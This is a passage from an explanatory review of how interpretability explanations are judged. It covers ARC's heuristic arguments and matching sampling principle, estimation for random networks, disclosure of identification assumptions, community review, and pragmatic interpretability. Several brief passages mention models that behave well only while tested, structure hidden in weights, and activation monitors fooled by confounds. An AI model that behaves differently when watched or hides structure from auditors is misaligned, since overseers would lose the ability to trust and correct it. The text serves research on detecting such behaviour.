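With no explanation, each output is as unpredictable as a coin flip. An OR gate outputs "true" for three of its four possible input combinations, so learning that the final gate is an OR reduces the surprise to 0.415 bits per output. Stating this takes 1 bit, because the gate could have been an AND. The NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern that makes the halves tend to disagree, which raises the chance of "true" from 75% to about 78%. Wherever the top half has an AND, the bottom half has an OR, and vice versa. Together with the NOT gates, this makes the bottom half always output the opposite of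 the top half. One of them is therefore always true, so the final gate always outputs "true".

This scoring fixes a weakness of causal scrubbing, which gives 100% to a hypothesis that explains nothing and often lowers the score when a researcher adds detail. With this scoring, the empty explanation has the worst total. Extra detail improves the total only if it reduces surprise by more bits than it takes to describe. The pattern of NOT gates barely does so at first, taking 15 bits to describe and reducing surprise by 15.08 bits.

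The totals depend on how one counts, however. Counting 1 bit for each gate assumes that AND and OR were equally likely beforehand, and ARC counts no bits for the idea of comparing the two halves. ARC also built this circuit itself, by filling in the top half at random and copying its opposite into the bottom half, so it knew there was no further pattern to find. For a trained network, nobody knows when to stop looking. ARC proposes comparing the total surprise with the amount of optimization that went into the network. If the two match, ARC would expect no better explanation.

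### Competing with sampling

Since 2025, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has also judged its estimates by a more practical standard, which *Competing with sampling* calls the matching sampling principle. The principle is a conjecture that, for any type of network, a method that works from the weights and an explanation of their structure can estimate the average output at least as accurately as running the network on random inputs, given the same amount of computation. Sampling with 1/ε² random inputs has an average squared error of ε² times the variance of the output.

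The motive is to estimate the frequency of disasters too rare to show up in tests. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three conditions hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, all three hold for one input in 10^18. A few million runs are enough to estimate the three rates separately, while seeing one catastrophe would take about 10^18. But if the conditions were not independent and always occurred together, catastrophes would be a trillion times more common than estimated.

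ARC requires such estimates to be "mechanistic", which roughly means that they never assume unseen inputs behave like the ones already seen. Suppose an explanation suggests that a network's average output is 0, but the network outputs 1 on the first 100 inputs checked. A sampler would estimate an average of 1, while a mechanistic estimator would add only those 100 outputs to the total and estimate 100 divided by the number of possible inputs. Ignoring the pattern looks unreasonable for an ordinary program, but it makes more sense for a model whose training rewarded it for looking good on tests, because its good test results are weak evidence of how it behaves on other inputs.

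ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Its first statement of the principle also had a loophole that let the explanation simply contain the answer. The current version requires accurate answers to randomly chosen questions about the network. The explanation may still be as large and unreadable as the network, since an algorithm will read it instead of a person. Even complete success would therefore support estimates of behavior, but might not support any mechanism claim that a person could understand.

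### Random networks and trained ones

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) report the best results so far in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. They studied multi-layer perceptrons with random weights and inputs drawn from a normal distribution (the bell curve). Their method is easiest to see in one neuron that outputs its input z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. If z follows the standard normal distribution, the average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399, which can be calculated without running the neuron. An average over 10,000 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.006.

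A neuron in the next layer receives a weighted sum of many such outputs, which again roughly follows a bell curve. The method calculates the mean and variance of each sum and how the sums vary together, then repeats this layer by layer. Versions that use more compute also track third- and fourth-order cumulants, which measure how far a distribution departs from a bell curve. Roughly speaking, the method treats everything it doesn't track as zero.

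They compared the estimates with averages over about 17 billion random inputs. In networks with 256 neurons per layer and two hidden layers, the best versions had a squared error about 1,000 times smaller than sampling with the same amount of computation. With four hidden layers, the error was 10 to 100 times smaller. With eight, the version that tracked fourth-order cumulants did worse than sampling. They also proved that, for a restricted class of networks and small enough errors, the advantage over sampling grows in proportion to width at fixed depth.

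The method did especially well on rare events. In one test, the researchers estimated how often an output neuron would exceed a threshold, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples. With that much computation, sampling gives worse estimates than guessing zero for events rarer than one in 5,695. The method's typical error was under 30% for events a hundred times rarer than one in 5,695.

But random weights are the most favorable case for presuming independence, because training hasn't arranged them to work together. When the researchers used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one, it learned slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training. They suspect that the estimates become less accurate once the weights are no longer random. *Low probability estimation*, a 2025 talk, covers earlier ARC experiments on small trained transformers. In those experiments,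 methods that used the networks' internals were better than plain sampling at estimating the probability of rare outputs, but worse than sampling that deliberately favors inputs likely to produce those outputs.

The other successes of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) also involve random problems. Its *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes methods that compete with sampling on problems such as random logic formulas. In 2026, ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* offered at least $100,000 in prizes for better estimates for random networks. AIcrowd, the contest's co-organizer, says the ultimate goal is to do the same for trained networks, which it calls "remarkably hard".

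For a trained network, someone has to find the structure that training has created and pass it to the estimator. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) acknowledges that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this kind, and calls continued failure "a huge red flag". The part of ARC's program closest to mechanism claims would detect when a model gets a good result for the wrong reason. It is mostly on hold, and nobody has yet turned it into a precise conjecture.

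The main objection to heuristic arguments is that they can miss structure nobody has noticed, which is what an auditor worries about most. ARC replies that a badly wrong estimate always has a reason, and that once someone states the reason, the estimator can use it. For example, a naive estimate of how often two neighboring numbers are both prime is wrong because one of them is always even. But finding the reason may not be feasible. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond what its inputs and outputs reveal, and someone could hide structure in a network's weights in the same way. ARC therefore plans to record structure as training creates it, which an auditor who receives only the finished weights can't do.

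### Stating the assumptions

The assumptions in a heuristic argument are at least explicit. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, want identification assumptions to be explicit in ordinary interpretability papers too. An identification assumption is a condition that must hold for the evidence to single out the claimed cause. They borrow the practice from econometrics, where researchers who claim that a policy caused an outcome normally state such conditions. Stating them hasn't ended disputes among econometricians, but it lets critics see which assumption to challenge.

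For the Mary-and-John circuit in GPT-2 small, Lin and Liu name three assumptions:

- The circuit contains every pathway that the model uses for the task.
- Replacing activations doesn't switch on parallel pathways that are normally inactive.
- The difference between the two names' logits captures the behavior.

A high faithfulness score doesn't test any of these. Lin and Liu sum up their complaint as "Validation is not identification."

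Researchers who credit a behavior to individual features of a sparse autoencoder assume that the autoencoder has found the model's own features instead of one of many possible sets. In 2025, Leask and colleagues tested this assumption by training autoencoders of different sizes on the same model, and found that about a third of the features in the larger one were missing from the smaller one. Earlier papers had not stated the assumption, so readers could not easily tell which of their conclusions this result weakened.

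Lin and Liu would have conferences require the following:

1. The abstract says whether the paper claims a cause or only an association.
2. If it claims a cause, the abstract also names the strategy for identifying it.
3. A numbered section lists the assumptions, with reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, the authors test it, show how the results change if it fails, or say what finding would count against it.
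5. The authors discuss what would remain of their conclusions if key assumptions failed.

To show that current papers fall short, Lin and Liu first had one person search and label the texts of ten papers, most of them well known. None of the ten had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed some assumptions. Five supported a causal claim with a score such as faithfulness without stating the assumptions the claim needed, and three partly did so. The two papers that kept scores and assumptions separate were both critiques of existing methods.

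They then had two people independently label 30 papers. Cohen's kappa, in the table below, measures how much the two agreed beyond chance, from 0 for chance-level agreement to 1 for perfect agreement.

| What the two people judged | Same label | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Type of claim in the abstract | 80% | 0.56 |
| Whether the paper states its assumptions | 57% | 0.26 |
| Whether it tests them | 77% | 0.52 |
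| Whether a score replaces them | 77% | 0.43 |

Nineteen of the 30 papers used a score instead of assumptions, or 26 if every disagreement between the two people judging the papers counts against the paper. No paper had a section on identification assumptions, and Lin and Liu treat this absence as a robust finding.

That last result is worthless as evidence. The two people saw only each paper's title, abstract, venue, year and research area, none of which can contain a section of the main text, so the count would have been zero however carefully the papers had stated their assumptions. Lin and Liu disclose that they used only abstracts. They say the low agreement about assumptions doesn't threaten the finding, and read it as a sign that papers state their assumptions unclearly. But people who see only abstracts might disagree because they have too little information. The remaining evidence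 is the audit of ten papers, which Lin and Liu picked themselves and only one person labeled.

The proposal doesn't depend on the audit, because a causal claim is hard to evaluate without knowing what must be true for it to follow from the evidence. A more serious objection is that authors would copy the same paragraph of assumptions into every paper. Lin and Liu answer that reviewers should demand assumptions specific to the study, along with findings that could refute them. Interpretability researchers can test such assumptions more easily than econometricians, who can't rerun an economy with one thing changed. For example, if a paper assumes that ablation doesn't switch on parallel pathways, anyone with the weights can ablate the circuit and look at what the other components do, and many other disclosed assumptions would also suggest a next experiment.

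### Checking by a community

Someone still has to run those experiments, and objections to a mechanism claim often appear years after peer review. Lan and colleagues therefore propose continuous reviewing, in which researchers would post replications, negative results, criticisms and partial findings on a shared platform, where others could add to them at any time. Much of this material already exists, but it is scattered across forum threads, chat servers and private messages.

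The community would turn recurring lessons into guidelines and revise them as the evidence changed. One simple suggested guideline is to run a method on random networks or scrambled labels and confirm that the result gets worse. Others are to test on random samples of the data, report the failures, and alter the prompts in more than one way.

Lan and colleagues open with the dispute over group operations, in which both conflicting studies had passed peer review. One check based on their guideline about random networks is to repeat the coset account's supporting experiments on networks that can't use cosets. This would have shown from the start how little those experiments proved. But no guideline would have produced the account that reconciled the two studies, because that took new research.

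The proposal also includes a record of the assumptions, experiments and other claims that each claim depends on. Such a record would show which claims a correction affects. In 2024, for example, Makelov and colleagues showed that replacing activations along a single direction can change a model's behavior even if the model doesn't normally use that direction. This weakens any claim that rests on single-direction experiments, but it doesn't directly affect the 87% score of the Mary-and-John circuit, because that score came from ablating whole components. At present, readers have to work out which claims are affected themselves, for every paper.

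Lan and colleagues point to shared standards in other fields. Biologists agreed on the minimum that a study of gene activity must report, and medical researchers use a system called GRADE to rate how certain a body of evidence is. The comparison with medicine is limited because doctors who disagree about a drug can usually agree on whether a patient survived, while interpretability researchers don't yet share a definition of a mechanism.

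The platform is still a proposal, and Lan and colleagues concede that it would be little use unless many people took part. They also warn that a study might seem rigorous merely because it passed a checklist, and they don't want anyone to trust the system before researchers have tested and refined it. Even a well-organized community can establish that researchers ran the right controls and reported them honestly, yet still be unable to choose between two explanations that predict the same result for every experiment anyone has run. Both would pass the audit.

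### Judging explanations by their use

Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research and helped discover the Mary-and-John circuit, considers it infeasible to faithfully explain anything beyond toy models. He thinks researchers should test interpretability methods on practical "downstream" tasks, such as finding a flaw that someone has hidden in a model. This approach is attractive because Redwood Research had trouble interpreting its own causal scrubbing scores. Researchers can compare a method with the best alternative that doesn't look inside the model, without having to decide what counts as a faithful explanation. For example, they might find that auditors catch 14 of 20 hidden flaws with the method and 9 without it.

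Researchers who still hope for full explanations can point to small networks. The accounts of modular addition, group multiplication and finding the largest number all supported proofs, so at least some trained networks have faithful explanations that people can find. But Shlegeris's claim is about larger networks, and the successes so far are limited to very small ones. *AlgZoo*, which the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published as a set of test cases for ambitious interpretability, contains trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. The largest one that ARC believes it more or less understands has 32 parameters. ARC put substantial effort into one with 432 parameters, which finds the second-largest number in a sequence, but failed to understand it fully. Even for this network, which has about 1/290,000 as many parameters as GPT-2 small, ARC would consider it a major breakthrough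 if an estimate from the weights matched sampling.

ARC draws the opposite conclusion to Shlegeris. It thinks researchers have neglected slightly complex networks, and that they need to be able to explain a network with a few hundred parameters easily before they can hope to explain one with billions. The collection has led to little progress so far. ARC's Jacob Hilton later described the progress he had seen on such models, outside ARC's other research, as "fairly marginal".

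In 2025, a similar emphasis on practical tasks became known as pragmatic interpretability. Its supporters improve their methods against measurable stand-ins for the real goal instead of trying to understand a model for its own sake. Joshi and colleagues point out that earlier research on explainable machine learning had also judged explanations by their purpose. They also acknowledge the approach's successes. Chess grandmasters have improved by studying concepts that researchers extracted from a chess-playing network, and adding a certain direction to a language model's activations can make it refuse requests. Neither result required showing that the explanation was the only one that fit.

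A method can work in one setting and fail in the next. In some studies, a decoder read a concept accurately from a direction in the activations, but pushing the activations in that direction didn't reliably change the model's behavior. In others, ablating a circuit suppressed a behavior on the test prompts but not on different ones. Joshi and colleagues argue that knowing what a method can identify, and under what assumptions, would let researchers predict where such failures will occur and run fewer experiments. Supporters of the practical approach can reply that they would discover the failures anyway by testing on more tasks. More testing helps if the failures show up in tests, but it doesn't help much with a model that behaves well whenever someone is testing it.

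How much a success reveals about the mechanism depends on how likely it would have been if the explanation were wrong. Suppose a monitor reads one direction in a model's activations and raises an alarm when the model is about to help with a harmful request. Its designers say that the direction represents harm, but it might instead represent the blunt style in which people wrote the harmful requests in the test. Say the monitor would pass the test with a probability of 95% if the designers are right and 90% if it only detects style. Someone who started out undecided between the two should now put the probability that the designers are right at

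0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 51%.

The test has shown that the monitor works on requests like these, but it has provided almost no evidence about why. Suppose the designers add harmful requests in polite language and harmless ones in blunt language, so that a style detector would pass only 10% of the time. If the monitor still passes, the probability that the direction represents harm rises to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.10), or about 90%. The designers could write this second test only because they had thought of style as a rival explanation. If the direction represents a third property that accompanies harm in both sets of requests, the monitor will pass again.
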